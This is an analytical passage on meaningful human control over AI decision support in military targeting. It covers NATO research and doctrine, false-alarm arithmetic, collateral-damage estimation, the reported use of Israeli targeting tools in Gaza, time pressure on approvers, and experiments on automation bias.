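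The group classifies control by when people exercise it, who exercises it and what they act on. Control may be real-time, as when an analyst rejects a nomination, or prior, as when an officer bars the software in advance from marking buildings in towns. One person may hold control, or several may share it, as the intelligence staff, the validation board and the commander do in targeting. Control may also be direct or indirect, depending on what they act on. The report also distinguishes planning and search algorithms, deep learning, generative AI and distributed AI, and has a section on how meaningful human control relates to NATO's Principles of Responsible Use. This research grew out of concern about weapons rather than headquarters software, and the report's first scenario is an armed ground robot in a tunnel.

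The group uses a "holistic bow-tie model", which connects the individual with the system, the organisation and society, to show how the methods of control fit together. An earlier version appears in the chapter *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024), six of whose ten authors belonged to HFM-330. Such a model is useful for targeting because it puts remedies at different levels side by side. If analysts accept too many false depots, a headquarters could redesign the screen, retrain the analysts or employ more of them, and a government could decide to accept fewer strikes.

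The report identifies 17 possible methods for securing control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, a defence news outlet, they range from design guidelines to measures of situation awareness and organisational training. The group recommends a human-centred design process that involves stakeholders early, and stresses that no solution works everywhere.

Boardman and McNeish report that the group's 2024 draft provisionally describes control as people's ability to make "informed choices in sufficient time" to influence AI-based systems and so bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one. The draft follows a system through design, testing, training and mission planning, execution and debriefing. In the debriefing, staff examine how people used the system as well as how it performed, and they need a way to report misuse or a loss of control. They also return to earlier stages when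 the operation changes. For example, a headquarters that had adequate control in a quiet month might have to reassess it quickly during an offensive.

The most useful part of the draft for a buyer is a set of sample requirements, with at least one for each dimension. One would require a system to give a trained person sufficient time to understand the situation and the state of the system, predict its behaviour, decide and act. The group deliberately left each project to define "sufficient" in measurable terms. A government buying the depot-finding module might require that analysts can open the source images within ten seconds and have at least eight minutes for each nomination, and then test this with real analysts in a simulated headquarters. "Sufficient" is as vague as "meaningful", but each project has to replace it with a figure, which makes it possible to see when a supplier or a headquarters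 has fallen short.

### Doubts about the research, and its standing

When control is spread across a whole system, it can be hard to say who failed to exercise it, and an officer who approves targets carelessly can blame the staffing, the screen and the training. NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply" requires named people. A headquarters can meet this requirement and still treat control as a property of the system if it names a person responsible for each part, much as the British rules require for training data. The HFM-330 approach then helps to decide what each person can fairly be held accountable for.

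*Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control* (2025) says it is still unclear how to turn meaningful human control into design requirements that engineers can verify. NATO STO's *Meaningful Human Control in Information Warfare*, the organisers' summary of the HFM-377 symposium (180 participants from 28 countries), calls for robust measures of such control, which suggests that existing ones are not good enough. The organisers see the speed and complexity of modern warfare, rather than "killer robots", as the real challenges, and they worry that human factors will become "the first victim of speed (again)". Much of the symposium concerned influence operations, but that worry applies at least as well to targeting.

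Boardman and McNeish warn that people may control each connected system separately but lose control of the combination. An analyst who understands the depot-finding module may know nothing about the ranking tool that uses its output. This risk matters for Maven, whose users build and connect their own applications.

None of this research is doctrine. An STO technical report presents a research group's findings, and no commander has to follow it. The current targeting doctrine is four years older than the report, and none of NATO's six principles uses the phrase "meaningful human control". The group hopes its 17 methods will be a basis for further research into practical solutions. The report's requirements would gain force only if someone wrote them into a contract, a targeting annex or the next edition of the doctrine.

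### Does the targeting process secure control?

NATO already has an elaborate procedure in which people check every target, so one can reasonably ask whether it also needs a theory of control. In *NATO's Targeting Process*, a chapter about autonomous weapons, Roorda (2015) argued that the procedure already provides most of the human control needed. The book containing the chapter was published by the headquarters of Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that prepares the alliance for future wars.

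Roorda notes that the law requires the effects of an attack to be lawful but does not require the weapon itself to be able to tell soldiers from civilians. People can meet the requirement by choosing where, when and against what to use a weapon. Before an attack, they check it against the law and the commander's orders in several phases of NATO's targeting cycle.

The targeting process leads to what Roorda calls the central decision, after which humans can no longer influence the direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is the decision to pull the trigger. For a cruise missile that its crew can reprogramme in flight, it is the decision to let the last chance to reprogramme it pass, and for a weapon that searches for tanks by itself, it is the decision to launch. The person deciding needs to know at least the situation, how the weapon will function, how the situation might change before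 the weapon takes effect, how accurate the intelligence is, and what the law and the orders require. If they are not convinced that the effects will be lawful, they must cancel the attack, postpone it, or reduce the uncertainty, for example by choosing a smaller area or collecting more intelligence. Roorda concludes that no weapon is truly autonomous and that the concept of meaningful human control seems redundant alongside existing law and good procedure.

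Roorda relied on people to do the planning that constrains the machine. Decision support is used in that planning, so it can weaken the argument even though no machine fires anything by itself. Software may now supply the commander's knowledge of the situation, how it is likely to change and how accurate the intelligence is. If it recommends munitions, it may also supply much of what the commander knows about the weapon. Only the legal and operational requirements would clearly come from elsewhere. The procedure can therefore keep every step it had in 2015 while giving the commander much less knowledge that is independent of the software.

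Roorda concedes in a footnote that his argument would fail if machines ran all of targeting, including setting the aims and choosing the time and place of an attack. He calls the idea "very disturbing, but fortunately also very unrealistic". Decision support does not go that far, but software can take over much of the process while people keep the first and last steps, so his exception is a matter of degree.

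### Reserving particular judgements

A different approach is to name the judgements that software may not make, however good it becomes. NATO's doctrine partly does this already by leaving the judgement on excessive harm to the commander. Additional Protocol I gives this approach some legal support, since it places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people.

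The judgements best left to people are those that require an evaluation and not just a fact. For the warehouse, they would include whether the remaining doubt is small enough to treat it as a military objective, whether the expected harm is excessive, and whether to go ahead after the facts have changed. Calculating how far fragments will fly can be left to a computer, which does it better.

*Meaningful Human Command* proposes a similar division for military robots. It defines meaningful human control broadly as direct oversight of a system's actions, with the ability to intervene, and points out that this is hard to reconcile with the benefits of autonomy. It proposes discussing command instead of control. That fits NATO's 2025 doctrine for operations, under which command is human and a staff does much of the controlling. The attraction for targeting is that commanders would keep the decisions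 that are properly theirs without having to supervise every calculation.

Even when a judgement is reserved for a person, software can effectively determine the outcome. If the screen shows one option, one harm estimate and a green light, the commander is still formally free to find the harm excessive but has little basis for doing so. A list of reserved judgements therefore has to specify what the person must see before making each one.

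### Present but not in control

Critics of "human in the loop" policies argue that a person can approve a strike without having real control over it. The term for this in the United Nations talks is "nominal human control". The person is there mainly to satisfy a policy and lacks the time, understanding or power to affect the outcome. Such a person may serve as what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame when something goes wrong, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

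Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) warns that it could be disastrous to assume that any human in, on or near the loop can oversee a complex system. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, describe how a drone pilot with a split second to strike and only partial information may rely heavily on the system's recommendation. If the system uses a deep neural network, it is also hard to find out how it arrived at that recommendation.

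Carnegie Council's example of a human in the loop is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet air defence officer. In 1983 an early-warning system, effectively a form of decision support, reported incoming American missiles. Petrov correctly judged it a false alarm. His reasons came from outside the system: he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. An officer with the same job and authority but without that knowledge would have been equally "in the loop", with less reason to doubt the warning.

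The criticism can go too far. An officer who has studied a district for months may have good grounds for approving a target there in seconds. Evidence, including experiments on automation bias, is needed to establish how often approval is merely nominal. The criticism also does not establish which judgements people should make. It is most useful as a test of the other two positions. Roorda's conclusion depends on humans continuing to "make the critical decisions", so he too needs to know which decisions are critical and whether the people making them know enough.

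### Next Generation Targeting

NATO Allied Command Transformation is developing Next Generation Targeting, a project that makes all three positions harder to maintain. It is meant to connect the members' national systems through modular AI and match a weapon or other means to every threat. The command expects it to reduce 10,000 potential targets to a prioritised list of 1,000 "critical engagements" and to cut the time from information to decision by more than half. The project will feed the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and "legal thresholds" to an automated targeting system. The command says human judgement remains "the ultimate authority".

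Trials were due at three exercises in 2026: the Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in June, Bold Quest in September and the Digital Backbone Experiment in October. NATO does not appear to have published any results, so the command's description is the only basis for judging the design.

Roorda's argument partly holds, because people still write the rules of engagement, state the commander's intent and make the final decision. In between, software would select and rank targets, match them to weapons and apply the rules. These tasks cover most of the second, third and fourth phases of the targeting cycle, in which Roorda expected people to acquire the knowledge for the central decision. The project is still some way from his exception, but much closer to it than he thought realistic.

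"Ultimate authority" also does not define which judgements are reserved for people. It establishes who can overrule the system, but a commander who never does so still has ultimate authority. If the software has already dropped 9,000 candidates, the commander's authority over them is theoretical unless somebody can review what it dropped and why. The command describes an interface that filters out the "noise" of the battlefield so that commanders can concentrate on strategic objectives. Commanders need such filtering, but it may also remove details that would give them reason to doubt a target.

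Nominal control is a serious possibility because people may have too little time to review each target. If one commander spent ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets, the list would take about 167 hours, or about a week of continuous work. NATO would divide the work, but the command also says the project can "shrink staff sizes" and enable staff to validate more targets. If a headquarters halved its staff and doubled the number of targets, each person would have a quarter of the time for each target. The project would improve control if the headquarters instead kept its staff and used the hours the software saves to check evidence, but the command's description points towards a smaller staff.

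### What a threshold can and cannot settle

The command does not define "legal thresholds". The most likely meaning is a limit on expected civilian harm, which is a good example of what can and cannot be encoded. Suppose the North Atlantic Council has permitted strikes in this operation that are estimated to kill up to five civilians, and the estimate for the warehouse is three.

Software can send any estimate above five to a higher authority, keep targets without an estimate off the list, and record which version of the limit it applied. It will do these things equally reliably at any hour, which most staffs cannot promise. Encoding this part of the rule would probably prevent some mistakes.

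A limit of five expected civilian casualties restricts the commander's authority, but it does not mark the line between lawful and unlawful attacks. A strike expected to cause six may be lawful if the military advantage is great enough and a higher authority approves it. Even a strike expected to cause three may be unlawful, because the limit does not account for military advantage, which the proportionality rule requires the commander to weigh.

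The military advantage of a strike can change while the estimate of civilian deaths stays the same. On Monday the warehouse holds forty missiles and the enemy has a dozen launchers within reach. By Wednesday, other strikes have destroyed every launcher, and the enemy cannot replace them for months. The estimate is still three deaths, so the software reports on both days that the target is within the limit. But on Wednesday the commander would be accepting those deaths to destroy missiles that the enemy cannot currently fire, which may well be excessive.

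Engineers could try to encode military advantage too, say by awarding ten points for each missile destroyed and deducting twenty for each expected civilian death. Whoever chose those numbers would still be judging, in advance and for every future strike, how much a civilian life weighs against a missile. In HFM-330's terms, this is prior control, which can be legitimate when someone sets narrow limits for a situation they know. But the person choosing these weights would lack most of the knowledge that Roorda requires for the central decision, including what the situation is at the time of the attack.

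Even the estimate of three depends on a choice to use an average. If the warehouse is empty on nine nights out of ten and thirty people shelter there on the tenth, the average is three. A system that compares averages would pass the target every night, but a commander who knew the pattern would ask whether people were sheltering there that night.

Software can still help with the part it cannot decide. It could warn the commander on Wednesday that the launchers are gone and that Monday's reasoning no longer holds. It could also block a strike request until the commander has written, in a sentence or two, what advantage the strike would bring that day and why the harm would not be excessive. The field for this explanation would start blank, with no suggested text.

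Writing that sentence a thousand times would slow a headquarters down, which is a fair objection in a war where missiles are already flying. To save time, the headquarters can give the judgement to more people. RUSI's *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* recommends changing how authority is delegated so that European forces can target quickly and on a large scale, with robust legal and ethical safeguards. At ten minutes a target, ten commanders with a hundred targets each would need about seventeen hours, and each could know one part of the front far better than a single commander could know all of it.

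## Checking targets and estimating civilian harm with AI output

Ten commanders with a hundred targets each still depend on checks their staffs made before they received the list. AI output can weaken quality control, validation, positive identification and the estimate of civilian harm in different ways.

### Quality control

When software marks a warehouse as a possible missile depot, NATO calls the result target discovery, which means only that the building deserves a closer look. Analysts must then establish details that include its location, function and significance. The detector gives a precise location and a label, which is a guess at the function. It gives no information about significance, which depends on the launchers and crews that would use the missiles.

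This work can go very quickly for obvious military objectives, but it takes more time and intelligence collection when a target is complex or close to civilian structures, and the warehouse is both. On a ranked list, its entry looks much like that of a tank in an open field, and a busy analyst cannot tell from the ranking which of the two needs another week of work.

Intelligence staff then lead quality control, which assesses how accurate the intelligence behind the target is. NATO wants this step to produce a consensus in the wider intelligence community, with help from specialists, about what the target does. For example, an engineer might point out that a warehouse thought to hold missiles has no power supply, although those missiles need cooled storage. Member states may also run their own quality control before they nominate a target.

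Such a consensus is strong evidence only if the people who agree had different grounds for their view. Suppose analysts from four countries all conclude that the warehouse is a depot. Their agreement is strong evidence if one relied on intercepted radio traffic and another on an informer in the town. But if all four saw the same label on the same image in the same platform, the last three added almost nothing to the first. Reviewers would do better to look at the raw image before they see the label, and the folder should record which model processed each piece of evidence.

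Old data can be hard to notice. A model can process a June satellite image in November, and unless the software keeps both dates, the finding will look current. A warehouse in the image may have held missiles in June and nothing since. Fused records make this problem worse because one entry can combine phone signals from the same morning with population figures that are years old.

### Validation

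Operations staff, rather than intelligence staff, lead target validation. The board first determines that the target is valid, then places it on a list. NATO's definition requires "continued compliance" with the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, so a target can become invalid after the board's decision. If the enemy moves its missiles out of a warehouse, for example, the warehouse may no longer be a valid target even though its entry on the list has not changed.

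Software could do more good than harm here. Each night it could compare every listed target with new images and return to the board any target whose evidence had changed or become outdated. Few staffs could do that by hand for a thousand targets.

When intelligence staff brief the board on the credibility of their sources, a model's score can mislead because it looks exact. A score of 0.9 measures how closely an image fits the patterns the model learned. It means a 90% chance that a building is a depot only if someone has checked that about nine in ten buildings the model scored at 0.9 in similar conditions were depots. Engineers call a model that passes this test calibrated. A model calibrated on summer images of one country may not be calibrated on winter images of another, though its scores will look just as exact.

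Misreading the score can also affect the legal assessment. NATO's rule, unlike the American view, treats doubt about a normally civilian object as a reason to consider it civilian. A board member who reads a score of 0.9 as near certainty may not recognise that there is doubt to resolve.

### Positive identification

Positive identification covers both a target's function and its location, and either can be in doubt. A warehouse has a fixed location, but its contents may be uncertain. A missile launcher on the road may be easy to recognize from a good photograph, but its recorded location can be out of date within minutes.

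NATO lists the means of identification as visual recognition, electronic and other physical signals, systems that tell friend from foe, and biometric data for people. These measure something about the object or person itself. A model's reading of a clear image probably fits the definition, which refers to "observation and analysis". Indirect signs, such as phone data, fit it less well. Human Rights Watch (2024), in an assessment of Israeli targeting tools, argues that a phone is not a reliable stand-in for its owner, because people in a war often change numbers and devices. It adds that neither phone masts nor a phone's GPS data is accurate enough by itself to locate someone for a precision attack.

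In dynamic targeting, the force must keep tracking the target to maintain identification, and must watch how civilians move around it. Suppose a launcher drives under a motorway bridge and the software picks up a similar vehicle on the far side. If the software carries the old label over, the screen shows an unbroken track even though the identification has lapsed and somebody has to establish it again.

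For time-sensitive targets, the task force commander sets the minimum requirements for identification in advance. Under a sample table in NATO's doctrine, staff are to engage a loaded Scud launcher immediately with any available asset if it is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure. The only entry for positive identification is "J2, J3 input", meaning input from the intelligence and operations staffs. The sample doesn't specify whether a single model's output, forwarded by the intelligence staff, would be enough, though real annexes may be more exact. A stricter entry could require two different kinds of sensor, an observation no more than ten minutes old, and a person who has looked at the image.

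### Why rare targets produce many false alarms

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A detector examines 20,000 objects in an area, of which 200 are missile launchers and most of the others are lorries, trailers and farm machinery. It finds 90% of the launchers and wrongly flags 2% of the other objects.

The system flags 180 of the 200 launchers and 2% of the other 19,800 objects, which is 396. Launchers therefore make up 31% of the 576 entries on the list. The false alarm rate is low, but most entries are false alarms because there are 99 times as many other objects as launchers.

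Analysts then check the flags. If they remove 80% of the false ones and mistakenly discard 5% of the launchers, 68% of the remaining flags are launchers. If they remove only 40% of the false flags, the share falls to 42%.

| Stage | Launchers | Other objects | Share that are launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All objects in the area | 200 | 19,800 | 1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 180 | 396 | 31% |
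| After analysts remove 80% of false flags | 171 | 79 | 68% |
| After analysts remove only 40% of false flags | 171 | 238 | 42% |

People can easily confuse "the detector finds 90% of launchers" with "90% of the detector's flags are launchers". Test results can make this mistake more likely. If the supplier's test images showed equal numbers of launchers and other vehicles, 98% of the detector's flags in that test would be right. The supplier could honestly report that figure, but in the field, where only one object in a hundred is a launcher, more than two-thirds of the same detector's flags would be wrong.

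The share of correct flags also changes as launchers enter or leave the area. If only 20 of the 20,000 objects were launchers because the rest had left, the detector would flag 18 launchers and about 400 other objects, so about 4% of its flags would be right. A headquarters still using last month's figure would not see the drop on the screen, because the software would work exactly as before.

A second source can remove many of the false detections. Suppose a radar satellite confirms 90% of the launchers on the detector's original list and wrongly confirms 10% of the other objects. About 162 launchers and 40 other objects remain, so 80% of the list is right. This works only if the radar's errors are independent of the detector's. If the second source is a report compiled from the detector's own flags, it will confirm all 576 objects, and the share of launchers will stay at 31% even though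 every folder lists two sources.

Neither NATO's doctrine nor the law attaches a percentage to reasonable certainty, but 68% seems too low to meet that standard when the doubt is whether a vehicle is military at all. That figure is an average over the whole list, though. Some entries will have a sharp photograph of a missile on its rails, and others will show a long shape under a tarpaulin. Analysts need to separate the clear entries from the unclear ones and send a drone to look at the unclear ones.

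The detector is very useful for deciding where to send that drone, even at 31%. A crew that follows its flags will find about thirty times as many launchers per object inspected as one that picks objects at random. The same output can therefore justify inspecting an object without justifying an attack on it. How much analysts improve on the output depends on how carefully they check it, and Human Rights Watch points to studies in which people scrutinised digital output less and kept relying on it when other information contradicted it.

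### Estimating collateral damage

NATO has no method of its own for estimating collateral damage. It uses the American one unless the targeting directive for an operation specifies another. Certified analysts start with the target's location and its distance from anything non-military. They model what a given weapon would do there, then vary the weapon, the method of attack or the time of day to reduce the harm. The result is an estimated level of collateral damage, which the headquarters compares with the level each commander may approve.

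A large bomb dropped on the warehouse at midday might damage a row of houses and kill workers in the yard. A smaller bomb with a delayed fuse would keep more of the blast inside the walls. At three in the morning, the yard would be empty but the houses would be full. The analyst compares combinations of weapon, fuse and timing to find one that destroys the missiles with the least expected harm.

Technical data on a weapon usually stay with the country that owns it, and NATO acknowledges that these data and the computer models may not be available to all members. An allied headquarters could therefore receive an estimate that it cannot recalculate.

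The method also has gaps. American models rely partly on tables of typical population density, so they may miss people who have just arrived. They often omit later harm, such as illness after a strike cuts the water supply, and secondary explosions, which could be the greatest danger when the target is a building full of missiles. NATO sends targets with chemical or industrial hazards to specialists, but it has no agreed method for estimating unwanted effects on computer networks or on people's attitudes and behaviour.

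Most importantly for AI, a casualty estimate depends on identifying the target correctly, however well the blast is modelled. On the list that is 68% right, 79 objects are not launchers. Suppose each is a lorry with two civilians in the cab. Staff who believe they are looking at launchers will count those 158 people as enemy crew, if they count them at all, so the estimate for each of the 79 strikes could be zero civilian deaths.

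AI could improve other parts of the estimate, for example by counting cars outside houses or detecting that a shelter has opened in a school. NATO requires certified analysts to document the actual collateral damage after a strike, and software could compare that record with the forecast to find the kinds of building for which the method is inaccurate.

### The dispute over numbers

Civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so lawyers judge proportionality by what a "reasonable military commander" would decide, meaning a trained and competent commander in similar conditions with the information available at the time. Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that AI decision support may turn this value judgement into a numerical calculation.

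In Dorsey's account, AI extends a trend that began with casualty models, blast calculations and risk matrices. The main example is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a limit on expected civilian deaths above which a commander must ask a higher authority, such as the limit of five in the warehouse example. The United States used such values, as did allies in coalition operations such as Inherent Resolve, the campaign against Islamic State. Dorsey fears that commanders come to treat the limit as the number of deaths that is acceptable, and then sign off on a calculation instead of weighing the case.

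AI could reinforce this because it quickly produces many estimates that seem optimal. Dorsey also expects anchoring, in which the first figure people see influences every later one. If the software estimates three deaths during capabilities analysis, the commander may settle on four or five even after new information suggests ten. Commanders who regularly follow such recommendations might also lose the skill to assess proportionality without them.

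There is a very strong argument against software that would recommend whether an attack is proportionate. Developers would have to train it on past attacks labelled as proportionate or not, so it would reproduce earlier commanders' standards, including the bad ones. Its recommendations would also depend on how closely each new attack resembled those cases, whereas the law requires a judgement about the specific attack in the circumstances at the time.

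Dorsey's argument is weaker against software that estimates how many people are in a building at a given time. The main reply is that occupancy is a question of fact, and a commander who has the facts wrong will weigh the wrong things, however good their judgement. Attackers must take all feasible precautions, and if a tool can show that a family has moved into the building next to a target, a force that declines to use it may kill people it could have spared. Dorsey accepts that such tools can in some cases help to protect civilians, and cites work by the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, on using AI to reduce civilian harm. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) also count humanitarian advantages among the opportunities, but they caution against assuming that a system "supports" people merely because it is called a support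 system.

Numerical estimates also help with accountability, which critics tend to overlook. If a commander recorded an estimate of three deaths and the strike killed eleven people, an investigator can ask why, but has little to compare with the outcome if the commander recorded only that the expected harm was acceptable. This supports recording the estimate alongside the commander's reasons, but not in place of them.

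Neither side has much public evidence. The most useful comparison would be between predicted and actual civilian harm in similar strikes planned with and without AI tools, but no armed force appears to have published one. Claims that AI makes strikes more careful therefore rest largely on what the tools could do and what their users say. Dorsey's case rests mostly on legal reasoning and research into how people use computers. The study cited for the loss of skill concerns AI-assisted design, which is very different from a commander approving strikes. Loss of skill is a plausible concern, but its extent in a real headquarters is unknown.

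### The reports from Gaza

The best-documented case outside NATO is Israel's use of target-generation systems in Gaza after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. Israel follows its own targeting procedures, and most public information about the systems' use comes from unnamed officers or the Israeli military.

By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military credited the AI system, Gospel, with helping to find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics called the system unproven at best.

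Lavender gives each person a score for suspected membership of an armed group, and officers reportedly choose the score above which a person becomes a target. Human Rights Watch connects Lavender with a technique that an Israeli intelligence officer described in a 2023 presentation. In that technique, developers start with people the military already suspects. The algorithm finds features these people share, then searches for the same features in the rest of the population. A book by the head of the same intelligence unit mentions features such as belonging to a chat group with a suspect, or repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Many civilians will have changed both, because the war has driven most people from their homes.

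Fortune (2024) relayed intelligence officers' claims that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. Its training data reportedly included some civil defence workers, which would have taught the algorithm to treat people like them as militants. Fortune could not verify these accounts, which came from an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) adds that officers knew the system made errors in about 10% of cases. One source said they would spend about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male.

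The reports do not define the 10% error rate. It probably means that about one marked person in ten was not a militant, which would be 3,700 of the 37,000 people marked. It cannot be the share of Gaza's civilians whom the system wrongly marked, because in a population of about two million that would have put some 200,000 people on the list. The error rate also depends on whom the military counted as correctly marked. The system reportedly marked some people with only a loose connection to militant groups, and counting them as militants would lower the reported error rate without reducing the number of mistakes.

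At 20 seconds each, one officer could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check described would remove women the system marked by mistake but pass every wrongly marked man, so it would do almost nothing about the errors that matter most. In the launcher example, this would correspond to analysts removing only a small share of the false flags.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that Israel uses a tool with the functions of "Where's Daddy?", which tracks phones and alerts operators when a marked person enters a certain place, reportedly often the family home, where an attack is most likely to kill relatives as well. Dorsey quotes an officer from Abraham's investigation as saying that forces could, without special permission, bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, even if the attack would kill 20 civilians. People familiar with the military's practices told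 the NZ Herald that it had significantly raised the number of civilian casualties it would accept, and some of them thought that automation had made this possible by producing targets so quickly.

Another tool estimated where civilians were by dividing Gaza into 620 blocks and using phone signals to show how many residents had left each one. Officers told journalists that these estimates informed their choice of weapons. But Israel had cut the power lines and strikes had damaged the phone network, so a block could look empty when its residents were still there but couldn't charge their phones. Human Rights Watch also examined data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. The data included population figures that matched a ten-year-old census, but Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the data for.

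In an account last updated on 19 October 2026, Israel's military (IDF, 2024) rejects the central claims and says that neither system selects targets. It describes Gospel as a system that suggests objects for an analyst to study, and Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. Under its rules, an analyst must independently examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. The military says that it assesses proportionality for each strike and never for whole categories of target. It told the Guardian that it aims only at military targets and follows the rules on proportionality and precaution.

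The military's account is partly compatible with the press accounts. An analyst who glances at a name for 20 seconds has formally made the identification, and a commander has formally approved the strike. But the two versions contradict each other on whether officers had blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists, and on whether they could accept a fixed number of civilian deaths for a whole class of militants. The military describes its rules in detail but gives no error rates, score thresholds or review times. The officers who described how the tools were used in practice spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot tell how typical their experience was. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where forces used the tools, or what other intelligence was combined with them.

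David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against jumping to conclusions in The National's *Israel's AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), because Israel had not given outsiders access to its systems. He said that if things were going wrong, it was because people had set the wrong rules, not because the machines were malfunctioning. This is a useful correction to accounts that blame only the software, but the rules and the software are hard to separate here. A rule that allows a 20-second check does far more damage when a system can list 37,000 targets than when analysts find a few a week by hand. The Israeli military could settle much of the dispute by publishing its records of how long each analyst had a file open and which sources they consulted, but it has not done so.

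## Approving recommendations under time pressure

How long an approver needs to review a target depends on what others have checked and on how well people notice software errors. Twenty seconds may be enough for a target that staff have studied for weeks, but far too little for one that software found a minute ago. Armed forces have strong reasons to speed up approval, and experiments since 2022 give some idea of the risks.

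### The case for faster targeting

Hart (2025) argues in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict* that NATO would have to strike hundreds of targets a day in a war against a major power, and that its present methods could not cope. Hart, a retired Royal Air Force intelligence officer, wrote the paper for the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), one of NATO's centres of excellence. In Libya in 2011, the alliance struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day, even against a fairly weak state. A shortage of aircraft is only part of the problem. NATO also has few targeteers (the specialists who prepare targets), because each needs formal training and accreditation, and its systems cannot process data fast enough. Legal and policy differences among the allies cause further delay.

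Hart wants cloud computing and AI to raise capacity more than tenfold without adding targeteers, a goal similar to that of NATO's Next Generation Targeting project. Ten times the Libyan rate would be 200 to 300 targets a day. He expects an enemy to cut communications and destroy headquarters, so ships, aircraft and army units would have to develop and attack some targets by themselves. Human control would vary by degrees with the situation. Leaders would closely control strikes that might provoke a nuclear response, while forces might have to hit enemy artillery faster than any person could decide. In such cases, software could direct an attack without a human decision, which goes beyond decision support.

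The argument deserves weight because delay can also kill. If legal review takes ten minutes, a launcher may fire at a city before it is struck. There is also some evidence that software can save labour on this scale. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an American army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

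But Hart does not explain how the same number of people would check ten times as many targets. He accepts that the technology would need thorough assurance, but assurance does not replace checking each target. He also advises Oracle, which sells the kind of cloud computing he recommends.

### How much time each strike gets

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. They are calculated for a case in which one person approves every strike, 24 hours a day, and a lawyer spends 30 minutes on each target.

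| Strikes in 24 hours | Time per strike for one approver | Total legal review | Lawyers needed on 12-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 48 minutes | 15 hours | 2 |
| 300 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 150 hours | 13 |
| 1,000 | 86 seconds | 500 hours | 42 |

The last row is plausible. Kahn and colleagues describe Maven as a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short period during the 2026 war with Iran.

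At 1,000 strikes a day, one approver working around the clock would have 86 seconds per strike to read what the target is, consider the estimated civilian harm and the legal advice, and decide. A real headquarters would need approvers to work in shifts, and NATO allows commanders to delegate. Ten people approving at the same time would have about 14 minutes for each strike. Delegating approval would not reduce the legal work, which would still take 500 hours.

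A headquarters can ease the pressure by reviewing more targets in advance. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 targets are bridges, bunkers and depots that staff validated before the fighting began. Lawyers spent 30 minutes reviewing each one then, so on the day they need only five minutes per target to check whether anything has changed. The 800 prepared targets take about 67 hours and the other 200 take 100 hours, so 14 lawyers can do the work of 42. The five-minute check still matters because families may have moved into a depot since the first review.

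Preparation helps much less with a missile launcher on the road. Staff can settle in advance which launchers are worth attacking and what evidence will count as positive identification, but they cannot know where a launcher will stop or who will be living next to it. Such targets may also appear in bursts. If drones find 20 launchers within ten minutes and all of them are about to move, a lone approver has 30 seconds for each, however few targets appear on an average day. As forces strike the prepared targets, fewer of them remain, so the share of newly found ones is likely to grow during a long war.

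### Experiments with wrong advice

An approver with 86 seconds could still be useful by catching the few recommendations that are wrong. Psychologists have long studied whether people catch such errors. Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice from software, or to miss something because the software gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

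*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task, a 2022 survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Sweden. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

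Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among people with the most background. A short introductory course might therefore make users too trusting, but Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone. Their survey provides little evidence about experts, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the questions on how AI works. It also predates the spread of chatbots, so public attitudes may have changed.

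Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to make the stakes feel higher. They showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, then asked them to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then returned without its symbol. Participants said which symbol they remembered, heard a robot agree or disagree at random, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

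When the robot disagreed, 135 students in a laboratory changed their answer 58% of the time, and 423 people online did so 67% of the time. In those rounds, accuracy fell from 72% to 54% among the students and from 65% to 41% in the online group. Whether the robot looked human or was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box made little difference. When the robot agreed, people's confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its agreement carried no useful information.

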